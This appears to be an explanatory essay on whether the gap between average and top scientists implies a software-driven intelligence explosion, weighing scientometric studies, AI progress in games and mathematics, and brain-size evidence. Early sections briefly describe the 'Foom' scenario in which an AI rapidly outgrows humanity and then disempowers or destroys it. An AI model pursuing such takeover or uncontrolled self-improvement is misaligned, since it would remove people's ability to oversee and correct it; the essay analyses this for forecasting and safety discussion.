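# Does the gap between average and top scientists imply an intelligence explosion driven by software?

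## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, so that their capability climbs faster and faster. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. In some versions, the AI systems also design and build more computer chips. In a software intelligence explosion, the chips stay as they are and only the software improves. One argument that this could happen starts from the observation that the best human scientists achieve far more than average ones, seemingly with much the same brains.

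In April 2023, the engineer Jacob Cannell published *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long debated the dangers of advanced AI. The essay argued that an AI would probably not become many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent within days or hours, a scenario Cannell called "Foom". A commenter named Vivek put the argument to Cannell as a question. If going from an average human to Einstein hugely increases scientific productivity with no increase in calculation, why could software alone not take an AI further in "whatever direction Einstein's brain is from the average human"?

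The inference also appears in more formal work. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that the brain's own algorithms leave room for improvement, partly because humans vary, and also because a brain has to satisfy biological constraints and evolution is a blind search. Including the better training data an AI could have, they estimate the room for improvement beyond human learning at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. They call their note rough, and they give no separate figure for how much of that range rests on differences between people.

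### Compute, software and science per unit of compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP per second measures how fast a machine performs them. A high-end AI chip of 2023 performed about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, by Cannell's figures. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning, which would take one such chip roughly thirty years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10²⁴, or a hundred times as much.

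In this debate, "software" means everything that determines an AI's ability except the amount of compute. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) include the system's architecture (how its parts connect), its training algorithm, its training data and the many small settings of the training recipe. They also include scaffolding, the programs around a finished model that let it use a web browser, for example, or that chain several models together.

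Video games show how software can improve on unchanged hardware. A games console's chips stay the same after it leaves the factory, yet programmers who have had a few years to learn its tricks can get more out of it than the first games did. Cannell uses video games to argue that this improvement runs out. Good programmers soon found the best that each generation of machines could do, and he thinks it very unlikely that any engineer, however clever, could get Unreal Engine 5, a modern graphics system, running on an Atari 2600. Both the improvement and its limit are ordinary, and both matter for Vivek's question.

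AI software has improved in the same way. Eth and Davidson report OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They call this an efficiency improvement because the newer system performs as well with less compute. A capability improvement lets a system do something that earlier systems did badly or not at all. The boundary is blurry because a developer who needs less compute to train a system can use the savings to train a larger, more capable one.

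Science per unit of compute is the scientific output that a mind or system produces for a given amount of calculation. If Einstein's brain performed about as many operations per second as an average physicist's, and he produced, say, a hundred times as much science in the same working life, then his science per unit of compute was a hundred times higher. Cannell uses a similar quantity, intelligence per FLOP.

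There are two quite different ways for an AI to score higher on this measure. Its developers can make each copy cheaper to run, so that the same chips hold more copies of equal ability, or they can make each copy a better scientist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical treatment of self-improving AI, points out that recent economic models mostly describe the cheaper copies. In those models the total amount of AI labour is

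L = C × A,

where C is compute and A is the efficiency with which the AI uses it. If A doubles while C stays fixed, twice as many AI researchers are at work, none of them any cleverer than before. The paper calls runaway growth of this kind an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a labour explosion, and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent. Vivek's question is about the better scientist. Einstein was one man, and what needs explaining is how much he did with one brain.

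### Foom and the slower alternatives

Cannell was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known proponent of a very fast takeoff. Cannell used "Foom" to mean that an AI at about the level of a single person reaches the capability of human civilisation as a whole within days or hours, and then disempowers or destroys humanity. He judged this possible but unlikely. The speed made it worth arguing about because people would have one try at making such a system safe and no chance to learn from a failure.

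His reasoning treats intelligence as something limited by a product of three factors:

intelligence = (intelligence per FLOP) × (FLOP per joule) × (joules of energy).

He writes a second version with dollars in place of joules, and the smaller of the two results sets the limit. A sudden gain of many orders of magnitude therefore has to come from better software (more intelligence per FLOP), better hardware (more FLOP for the same energy or money) or more resources.

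Cannell thought he could rule out the hardware routes on a timescale of days. New chips take months or years to arrive. In 2023 he estimated that fewer than a million high-end AI chips existed, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a day. He guessed that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each further level of capability would take about ten times more. At the upper figure, an AI that seized all those chips would not quite get one level above human in a week. At the lower figure it might get three levels above, though he gave this whole scenario a low probability. Cannell said at the time that growth in computing power would eventually change his estimates, and the stock of chips has grown since.

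That leaves software, where Cannell saw most of the uncertainty. Vivek's question also concerns software, because the step from an average person to Einstein looks like a large rise in intelligence per FLOP with everything else in the formula unchanged.

Someone who rejects Foom can still expect slower but dramatic change. Another commenter, Mishka, described a company that builds an AI researcher as good as its own technical staff, then runs many copies of it to develop better AI researchers, so that progress accelerates rapidly. Cannell replied that this part of the scenario was close to what he would have written himself, but he disputed Mishka's further claim that large training runs would become infrequent. He thought they would stay important as long as they were the only way for models to acquire lasting new knowledge. A third participant expected a gain of about two orders of magnitude,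 give or take one, over six to twelve months. The same person expected each of the first few generations of AI to take a few months and to be less than twice as good as the last. Both forecasts can be right only if later generations arrive much faster or improve by much more.

This slower picture is close to what people now call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while compute stays fixed. Eth and Davidson start it when AI can do every task in AI research and development, and suggest that dramatically more advanced systems could follow within months. Other versions take years. The explosion doesn't require a sudden leap, because ordinary improvements speed up the research that leads to further improvements.

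Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI together with robots builds more chips. All three could run at once. Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed to find out whether better software alone would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion, though they concede that hardware probably would not stay fixed in reality. Factories and power stations take time to build, so an explosion that needed neither could happen before society was prepared, and rules that regulate AI by tracking chips could fail to catch it. Einstein's example is relevant only to the software loop, because it gives no reason to expect cheaper chips.

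### The five premises

Spelled out, the inference from great scientists to a software intelligence explosion has five premises:

1. The best scientists do far more science than average ones.
2. They do it with about the same brain hardware.
3. What separates them is therefore like software, which an AI or its developers could change.
4. Changes of that kind can continue well past the best humans at the same compute.
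5. An AI improved in this way would find the next improvements fast enough for progress to accelerate.

The first three are about people and the last two are about machines. Vivek states the first two in the question. The third is implied by the word "software", and the fourth by the idea of going further in the same direction. The fifth is not in the question, though "foom" presupposes something like it.

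The argument needs all of its premises. If Einstein owed his standing mostly to luck and reputation, there is no great gap in ability to explain. If he had a much larger or faster brain, the gap shows what extra compute can achieve, and an AI would need extra chips to make the same gain. The third premise could fail even if the second holds. Two brains of equal size might differ in some property of living tissue that has no counterpart in a computer program, and knowing about that difference would not help an AI developer.

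Einstein's example shows at most that a human brain can run software as good as his, not that the same hardware could run anything better. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise about what is possible beyond the level of the best humans.

If the fourth premise is false and ability stops near the human maximum, an AI that began as an average researcher could still climb to Einstein's level. That gain would happen only once, but it would apply to every copy. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a developer with enough compute to train a leading AI system could then use that compute to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected many millions within a few years. They caution that the first systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the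 work of only a few thousand people. Even so, raising every copy from average to exceptional would multiply their combined output by roughly the gap between the two kinds of scientist, as long as the copies did not simply repeat one another's work.

If the fourth premise is true and the fifth is false, better software exists well beyond the human range but gets harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding it. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle and work through an example. The first doubling of software capacity after full automation takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before: 41 days, then 55, 74 and 100. Although progress slows throughout, software capacity still doubles five times in about 300 days, a 32-fold increase. By their very rough comparison, that is similar to a year's improvement in leading AI systems in 2025 from all sources,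 including chips and spending, except that it would start from systems already able to do all of AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress, or where the gains soon peter out.

Someone who rejects the fourth or fifth premise therefore rejects an explosion, but may still have to reckon with a very large change. If any of the five premises is false, the example of Einstein no longer supports a software intelligence explosion, but one could still happen, because there are other arguments for it. Eth and Davidson's own argument is based on how fast AI software has improved compared with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and does not depend on exceptional scientists.

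### Cannell's first reply

Cannell replied to Vivek that science is often a winner-take-all race, so Einstein's fame exaggerates his lead in ability over less celebrated contemporaries such as Lorentz and Minkowski. He added that the most intelligent humans show the brain's upper potential, and that ability levels off there.

The point about fame challenges the first premise. The claim of a levelling-off challenges the fourth, as does the essay's longer argument that the brain is already a reasonably efficient design for the kind of intelligence it produces. Vivek asked in response whether Cannell had specific evidence for a plateau near the level of the top humans, or believed in one because it fitted the rest of his view. Cannell did not dispute the second premise in his reply, as he never suggested there that Einstein's brain performed more calculation than anyone else's.

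## How much more the best scientists achieve

Cannell's remark about fame raises the question of how to measure the gap between Einstein and an ordinary physicist. It could be a gap in underlying ability, which a good enough test might detect. It could be a gap in scientific output, with Einstein making many times more discoveries in one career. Or it could mean the engineering effort needed to bring a machine from the ordinary physicist's level up to Einstein's. The gap can be small on one of these measures and enormous on another, and some of the disagreement about Einstein comes from people using different ones.

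### A small gap or a large one

The best-known picture of a small gap is in Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He preferred a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end, the last two side by side, and the rest of the scale for minds that nobody has yet built.

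Yudkowsky was measuring the distance between brain designs. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be far to the right. Hofstadter may have had a different measure in mind, such as output in physics, on which the village idiot and the mouse would both score zero.

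Running shows how both can be right. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

In theoretical physics, we can expect a small difference in ability to produce a large difference in output, because the open problems are those that everyone who tried has so far failed to solve. A physicist slightly more able than all the others can solve several of them, while one slightly less able may solve none, even though the two would do about equally well in an exam. If this explains Einstein's lead, the lead depended partly on how able other physicists were. In a department full of Einsteins, or among thousands of copies of one AI, the others would already have solved most of the problems that each could solve.

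There is a catch in all this talk of small and large differences in ability. Suppose that output grows exponentially with ability:

output = e^ability.

Suppose an average physicist has an ability of 10, Einstein has 14, and output is proportional to e^ability. Einstein then has 40 percent more ability and about 55 times the output. If we instead measure "talent", defined as e^ability, output is proportional to talent and Einstein has about 55 times as much of it. A small gap with steep returns and a large gap with proportional returns are therefore the same model in different units. Both imply the same output for each physicist, so counting papers cannot favour one over the other.

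This doesn't undermine the first premise, which only concerns output. It is a problem for the later step from Einstein to an AI beyond Einstein. Someone who thinks of the gap as small will say that a little more of the same would give another 55-fold gain, while someone who thinks of it as large will say that such a gain would need 55 times as much talent. To settle the disagreement, they would need to measure ability by something other than output, such as the number of changes to a brain or program that separate the two levels, or the work an engineer would have to do to make those changes. The engineering distance therefore matters, even though it is the hardest of the three to measure.

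### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted publications by 6,891 chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916, and contributions by the physicists in a published history of physics. He found that the number of people with n contributions was about 1/n² of the number with one, and that about 60 percent of all contributors had only one (Coile, 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*). For every 10,000 authors with a single paper, the rule gives 2,500 with two, 100 with ten and one with a hundred.

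This distribution is very unequal. If the number of authors with n papers falls as 1/n², the total number of papers they write falls only as 1/n. Authors with 100 to 200 papers then account for about as many papers in total as authors with 10 to 20, and the pattern continues upwards. How much of science comes from the very top therefore depends on where the rule stops holding, and Lotka's evidence is weakest there. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, found that Lotka had cut off the upper end of his data to an extreme degree. He fitted his line for physicists to the first 17 points and his line for chemists to the first 30. Lotka's law is good evidence that prolific scientists far outproduce typical ones, but applying it to anyone like Einstein is an extrapolation.

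In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, the physicist William Shockley (1957) found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others in the same kinds of laboratory. He noted that people differ much less in simpler feats, such as running a mile or speaking quickly. Zener (1968) used Shockley's data to describe a typical laboratory, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing over four years and a very small fraction wrote a large share of the papers. AI Impacts cites a lower ratio from the same study, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Both ratios compare the top with the bottom, so the ratio of top to average, which the first premise concerns, must be smaller.

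Shockley also offered an explanation, which the ecologist Brian McGill sets out in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles:

1. think of a good problem
2. be able to work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
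8. persist with the changes the journal wants.

If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, then

rate of publication ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈.

Being 50 percent better than average at any one hurdle is not extraordinary, but a researcher who is that much better at all eight publishes 1.5⁸ times as much as average, or about 26 times. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. The model therefore predicts that the logarithm of output will be normally distributed, which makes output itself log-normal. McGill reports that Shockley found this pattern in both laboratories and university departments.

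If Shockley was right, the gap looks more manageable for an AI developer, who could look for eight moderate improvements instead of one 26-fold leap, though a single very weak factor would still sharply reduce output. But five of the eight hurdles concern writing, submitting and revising. Someone 50 percent better at only those five would publish nearly eight times as much (1.5⁵) and might have no more scientific insight than anyone else.

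The log-normal pattern also fits other explanations. McGill's readers pointed out that early success brings money, students and attention, which bring more success (sociologists call this the Matthew effect), and that senior people accumulate papers from their teams' work. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, link each shape of output distribution to a mechanism, and the log-normal to "proportionate differentiation", roughly the idea that people's totals grow by different percentages, so that leads compound. This seems to fit the Matthew effect at least as well as it fits the hurdles explanation.

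In *Research Productivity and Publication Output*, Schwartz compares library science with other fields and concludes that intellectual traits, education, institutional support and available time don't help explain why some scholars publish more than others. This weakens the first premise less than it may seem to, because the premise doesn't rest on paper counts alone. Universities have also already selected researchers for intellect and training, and a trait that varies little within a group can't explain much of the group's variation in output.

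Citations are a better guide than paper counts to whether anyone found the work useful, though they bring in luck. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate luck from the person in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016). They found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first of a career, the last or any in between. That led them to a simple model:

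impact of a paper = Q × p.

Here p is the luck of the individual paper, with the same odds for everyone. Q is specific to the scientist and stays roughly constant through a career. With the same luck, a scientist with twice the Q has twice the impact. Productivity is a separate factor, because a scientist who writes more papers has more chances at a very lucky one.

Sinatra and colleagues found that Q varies between scientists. If luck and productivity explained everything, it would be about the same for everyone. So some scientists seem to have a lasting advantage in getting their work noticed. That advantage need not be ability, because a famous laboratory, excellent students or a well-known name would also raise the citations of every paper a person wrote, and therefore their Q.

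### Fame and replaceable discoveries

Cannell wrote that ability passes through "something like a softmax to produce fame". A softmax is a formula that turns scores into shares of a total. Each person's share is e raised to their score, divided by the sum of e raised to each person's score. Three physicists with scores of 10, 9 and 8 would get about 67, 24 and 9 percent of the fame. The first physicist's score is only a quarter higher than the third's, but he gets more than seven times as much fame. 80,000 Hours similarly argues in *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) that if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations, citations will be much more unequal than scientific ability.

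Cannell's examples were Hendrik Lorentz and Hermann Minkowski. Lorentz published the transformation equations central to special relativity in 1904, a year before Einstein's paper. In 1908 Minkowski recast the theory as the geometry of a four-dimensional spacetime, which Einstein later needed for general relativity. Few people outside physics have heard of either man. If Lorentz was within a year or two of special relativity, the fact that Einstein got there first is poor evidence that he was many times more able.

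In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that most discoveries are potentially multiple, meaning that if one scientist had missed them, another would have made them before long. He still thought great scientists were not dispensable, and used Lord Kelvin as his example. In some 400 of Kelvin's papers and addresses, he found at least 32 discoveries that other people had also made independently. Any one of these could have been made without Kelvin, but it took 30 other people, including Helmholtz and Rayleigh, to make them all.

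Merton's count is close to what the first premise needs because it compares discoveries, not fame. But it doesn't establish a thirty-to-one ratio between Kelvin and an average scientist, because the thirty scientists were far from average and did plenty of work besides matching Kelvin's discoveries.

Einstein's career looks similar. Marian Smoluchowski worked out a theory of Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a fluid) at about the same time as Einstein. David Hilbert was very close to the equations of general relativity in November 1915, after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem that summer. But each rival's work overlapped with only one part of Einstein's. Cannell's objection therefore works well against any single discovery but much less well against a whole career. Einstein also benefited from timing, because he was born in 1879 and reached working age just as physics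 was opening up to new discoveries.

Economists have tried to measure what happens when a top scientist dies. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) tracked the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died in mid-career. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined whole fields after 452 such deaths. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published about 8 percent more and made up for the loss within five years. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited.

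Both studies track what other people did after a star scientist died. They can't show what the star would have gone on to discover, so they don't establish that stars matter little. A star's death also frees grants, journal space and attention, so some of the newcomers' success may come from resources the star had been using. This weakens the case for a large gap in ability, since it suggests that part of a star's output comes from holding those resources.

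Waldinger's studies of Nazi Germany point the other way. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and later Allied bombing destroyed university buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the two kinds of loss. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (SD, the usual unit of spread), and the damage lasted for decades. Losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 SD, and the department recovered. Losing star scientists did the most harm. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), also by Waldinger, found no sign that the colleagues who stayed behind became less productive, which suggests that the departments lost mainly the stars' own work. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so the departments' losses don't measure the loss to science worldwide.

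### Would 1,000 Einsteins outdo 10,000 average scientists?

Vivek asked Cannell whether a group of Einsteins would achieve more than a group of ten times as many average scientists. This is a good question because it leaves out fame. If contributions simply add up, the Einsteins achieve more when each does more than ten times as much as an average scientist.

Vivek was 90 percent confident in the Einsteins for theoretical physics and 60 percent for chemistry. Vivek also guessed that the best scientist in a field is more than three times as productive as the hundredth best, given the same equipment and junior staff. Vivek said these were impressions, partly second-hand.

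Cannell vaguely agreed with the odds. He thought the folklore about engineers who are ten times as productive as their colleagues was "reasonably correct" in programming, his own field, though it depended on the task. On easy tasks, typing speed and the time needed to compile the program may set the limit. The other extreme is theoretical tasks that need a particular combination of talent, knowledge, long effort and luck. Since Cannell accepts a gap of around tenfold in at least some kinds of work, he disagrees with the first premise less than his remark about fame suggests.

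He disagrees more about where the gap comes from. He wrote that exceptional programmers are partly more intelligent, but have also started earlier and concentrated harder for longer, and that these advantages compound over the years. For an AI, the equivalent of extra years of practice is extra training, which uses compute. To the extent that Einstein was ahead because he had spent more hours thinking about physics, his example doesn't show that the same amount of computation can produce more science.

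"Average" can also mean either the median or the mean, and in a log-normal distribution a few prolific people pull the mean well above the median. Suppose a scientist 2 SD above the median, on a logarithmic scale, produces 55 times as much as one 2 SD below it, which is close to Shockley's fifty. Someone 3 SD above the median, about one scientist in 740, then produces 20 times as much as the median scientist but only 12 times the mean. A thousand such people would produce twice as much as 10,000 median scientists, but only slightly more than 10,000 scientists with mean output. A modest allowance for the Matthew effect would reverse the second result.

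Scientists' contributions also don't simply add up. A thousand Einsteins would often work on the same problems, and someone would still have to run the experiments. But if general relativity required holding more ideas in mind at once than an average physicist can, hiring more average physicists would not have produced it, at least not soon. The gap that matters most for an intelligence explosion is the one among AI researchers, whose work may involve a quite different mix of theory and experiment.

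On this evidence, the best scientists in the more theoretical fields seem to achieve about ten times as much as the average, and probably more in some of those fields. Claims of a hundredfold gap or more mostly use fame as the measure, or compare the best with people who publish almost nothing.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky's scale seems to imply that if the village idiot and Einstein have nearly the same design, an AI should pass from one level to the other very quickly. Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, gave the extreme version, in which an AI matches an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Alexander had once found this argument really convincing, but he began to doubt it after seeing AI Impacts' findings about games.

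Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Beginners are at around 800 and world champions around 2,800. AI Impacts estimated that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800, and later that they took around fifty to go from beginner to superhuman. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range, and AI Impacts later estimated that they took over thirty to go from beginner to superhuman. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player ever until 1994. In the video game StarCraft, AI took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level.

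Some crossings were faster. Computers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. AI Impacts concedes that the cases it knows best are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently. It also draws only a weak conclusion from human variation, partly because harmful mutations would make people differ no matter how hard it was to build a better mind. Calendar years are a crude measure of engineering effort, since a large company does much more work in a year than a small group of enthusiasts.

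Even with these reservations, the decades AI took to cross the human range in chess are hard to reconcile with the idea that this range is very narrow. One explanation Alexander suggests is that most people use very little of their brain's power on chess. He imagines a child with an expensive gaming computer that is locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations per second on a machine capable of billions. A weak chess player may be in her position, while a strong one has found a way to use more of the brain. On this account, two similar brains can differ greatly in chess ability, and an AI that has to be built for chess from the bottom up will take a long time to get from the weak player's level to the strong player's.

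AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed human players after a day or so of training. The engineering distance is the decades of work its designers drew on, not the length of one training run, so AlphaZero isn't a counterexample. The run also took a lot of computing and practice. According to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, it used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips and far more games than any human expert plays in a lifetime.

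Growth in computing power complicates the older cases even more. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every two years, it grows about a million-fold in forty. As one of Alexander's readers explained, early chess programs won mainly by looking further ahead, and each extra move multiplies the work. If there are thirty possible replies at every turn, a program that examines all of them needs nearly a million times more computation to look four more moves ahead. So a large part of the improvement over those forty years came from faster computers. If chips had stayed at their 1950s level, programmers would have needed much longer and might never have finished. Forty years is therefore an underestimate of the time needed to cross the range with software alone.

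The game of Go also provides evidence in favour of software. Another reader described AlphaGo as running on 1,200 ordinary processors and 170 graphics chips. Its stronger successor, Master, played on a single machine and won fifty games in a row against top professionals. A third reader recalled Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, saying that Master also needed about nine times less computation to train. The comparison is imperfect because Master ran on a newer chip made specially for neural networks. Still, better software seems to have produced stronger play with much less computation within about a year.

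AI systems have more recently crossed part of the human range in mathematics, and did so faster than in any of the board games. In 2024 a pair of Google DeepMind systems scored 28 points out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and missed the gold-medal standard by one point. People had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. The contestants are all exceptional, so this covers only a narrow band near the top of the range for their age. Both companies let their models do far more computation per problem than a chatbot normally does, by reasoning for longer or by following several lines of thought in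 parallel. Neither published how much, so it is impossible to say what the earlier systems would have scored with better software on the same chips.

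## Whether the best scientists differ in hardware or in software

Estimating how much computation lies behind a person's achievements is just as hard as estimating it for an AI. The second premise is that the best scientists have about the same brain hardware as everyone else, and the third is that they must therefore differ in something like software. The evidence for equal hardware is fairly good if hardware means brain size, but it is much harder to show from this that the difference is in software.

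### What would count as more hardware

Brains calculate mainly at synapses, the junctions where one neuron (nerve cell) passes a signal to another. A rough measure of a brain's compute is therefore

operations per second = number of synapses × signals per synapse per second.

A brain could have more synapses because it is larger, because it packs more neurons into the same space, or because each neuron has longer dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of its incoming signals. Its neurons could also send signals more often, which would use more energy.

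Some differences in tissue would make a brain better without adding any operations. For example, a neuron that times its signals more precisely may convey more information with each one. Wiring is harder to classify. A brain's pattern of connections is living tissue, so it seems to be hardware, but the corresponding pattern in an AI is part of its architecture, which counts as software. If Einstein's advantage lay in how his brain regions were connected, an AI developer might be able to copy it.

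Of these properties, researchers have measured only brain size in large numbers of living people. They can still count a brain's neurons only after death.

### Brain volume and test scores

The first study to compare brain scans with intelligence tests, by Willerman and colleagues in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 students. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The estimates shrank as the samples grew. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 194 samples totaling 26,764 people and found a correlation of 0.24 among healthy participants. They also repeated the analysis in 432 ways, using other reasonable choices of which samples to include and how to combine them, and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. They regard their estimates as an upper limit, because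 researchers had been more likely to publish strong correlations than weak ones.

Single large studies avoid the problem of selective publication. Two of them used UK Biobank, a health study that has scanned the brains of thousands of middle-aged and older British volunteers. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019), whose analysis was registered in advance, found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and intelligence test scores among 13,608 people, after allowing for height, social background and ancestry. The main test was crude, with 13 questions in two minutes, and the scores of people who took it twice correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Such noise weakens the measured correlation, and correcting for it would raise 0.19 to roughly 0.24.

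Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, had a larger sample, in which 18,426 people had a scan and at least one test score. They combined four tests into one measure of general intelligence and found a correlation of 0.276. The better tests probably explain most of the increase over Nave and colleagues' result, though Cox and colleagues also made fewer adjustments.

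How much larger, then, should we expect an exceptional person's brain to be? Suppose that Einstein would have scored 4 SD above the general mean on a good intelligence test, as about one person in 32,000 does. At a correlation of 0.24,

expected difference in volume = 0.24 × 4 SD ≈ 1 SD.

Cox and colleagues' participants had an average brain volume of 1,168 cubic centimetres with an SD of 111, so 1 SD is about 9.5 percent. Einstein's brain should therefore be about 9 percent larger than average. With the lowest and highest of Pietschnig and colleagues' estimates, the difference would be 4 or 14 percent. The expected difference from an average physicist is smaller, because physicists also score well above the general mean. If an average physicist is at 2 SD, Einstein's brain should be about 5 percent larger than that physicist's.

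These percentages are tiny beside a tenfold gap in output. For a brain 9 percent larger to produce ten times as much science, output would have to rise with roughly the 26th power of brain volume. But about one person in six has a brain at least 1 SD larger than average, and hardly any of them are close to Einstein. An AI developer wouldn't expect much from 9 percent more compute either. If each new level of capability takes ten times as much compute, as Cannell guesses, an extra 9 percent would add less than a twentieth of a level.

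The calculation assumes that the relationship stays linear far above the mean, where there is almost no evidence. In a random sample of 26,764 people, we would expect fewer than one to score 4 SD above the mean. Nobody has scanned a large group of Nobel laureates, and scoring high on a test is not the same as doing great science.

Volume itself may not produce the correlation. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 SD on average, yet Cox and colleagues report little or no difference in mean intelligence. If extra volume by itself raised scores at the rate the correlation suggests, men would average about five IQ points more than women. The same difficulty applies to neuron counts. Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Gundersen's *Neocortical Neuron Number in Humans* (1997) reports about 23 billion neurons in the average man's cortex and 19 billion in the average woman's. A review, *Genetic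 variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, suggests that other features of structure and connectivity make up for the difference in size.

A correlation of 0.24 means that volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in test scores. The other 94 percent includes measurement error, health, motivation on the day and every physical property of the brain other than its size, so it can't all be put down to software. Cox and colleagues added several of these properties, such as the amounts of grey and white matter and the condition of the white matter, which consists mostly of the long fibres that connect distant regions. Together, these measures accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation in intelligence among older participants, but only 5.4 percent among the middle-aged. Some of what they measured in the older group was probably damage from ageing, which has little to do with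 why one 30-year-old physicist is better than another.

### Einstein's brain

When Einstein died in 1955 at the age of 76, his brain weighed 1,230 grams. An average man's brain weighs about 1,400 grams, but brains shrink with age, so Einstein's was probably somewhat lighter than average. The correlation between brain size and intelligence would predict one about 9 percent heavier than average. One light brain doesn't refute such a weak correlation, but it shows that a great physicist doesn't need a large brain.

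Researchers have since looked for other unusual features in Einstein's brain. Marian Diamond and colleagues (1985), in *On the Brain of a Scientist*, compared four patches of his cortex with the same patches in 11 other men. In one patch, Einstein had significantly fewer neurons per glial cell (glia support and supply the neurons). Britt Anderson and Harvey (1996) found that the cortex in part of his right frontal lobe was thinner than in five other men, with more tightly packed neurons. Sandra Witelson and colleagues (1999), in *The Exceptional Brain of Albert Einstein*, used Harvey's photographs and reported that the parietal lobes, which help with spatial reasoning, were 15 percent wider than those of 35 other men and lacked a fold called the parietal operculum. Dean Falk and colleagues (2013), in *The Cerebral Cortex of Albert Einstein*, studied a fuller set of photographs and concluded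 that the fold was present, drawing attention instead to unusual folding in the frontal lobes.

We can't learn much about ability in physics from any of this. Diamond and colleagues compared four patches, and even if the brains don't differ, four comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold will produce at least one false alarm about 19 percent of the time. The problem is worse when researchers examine a famous brain without first deciding what to look for. Suppose an anatomist checks 50 independent features and calls a brain unusual in any feature where it falls among the most extreme 5 percent. An ordinary brain will be unusual in two or three features on average, and 92 percent of ordinary brains will be unusual in at least one. Nobody had predicted which feature would matter, or in which direction, so researchers could connect almost any oddity they found with genius.

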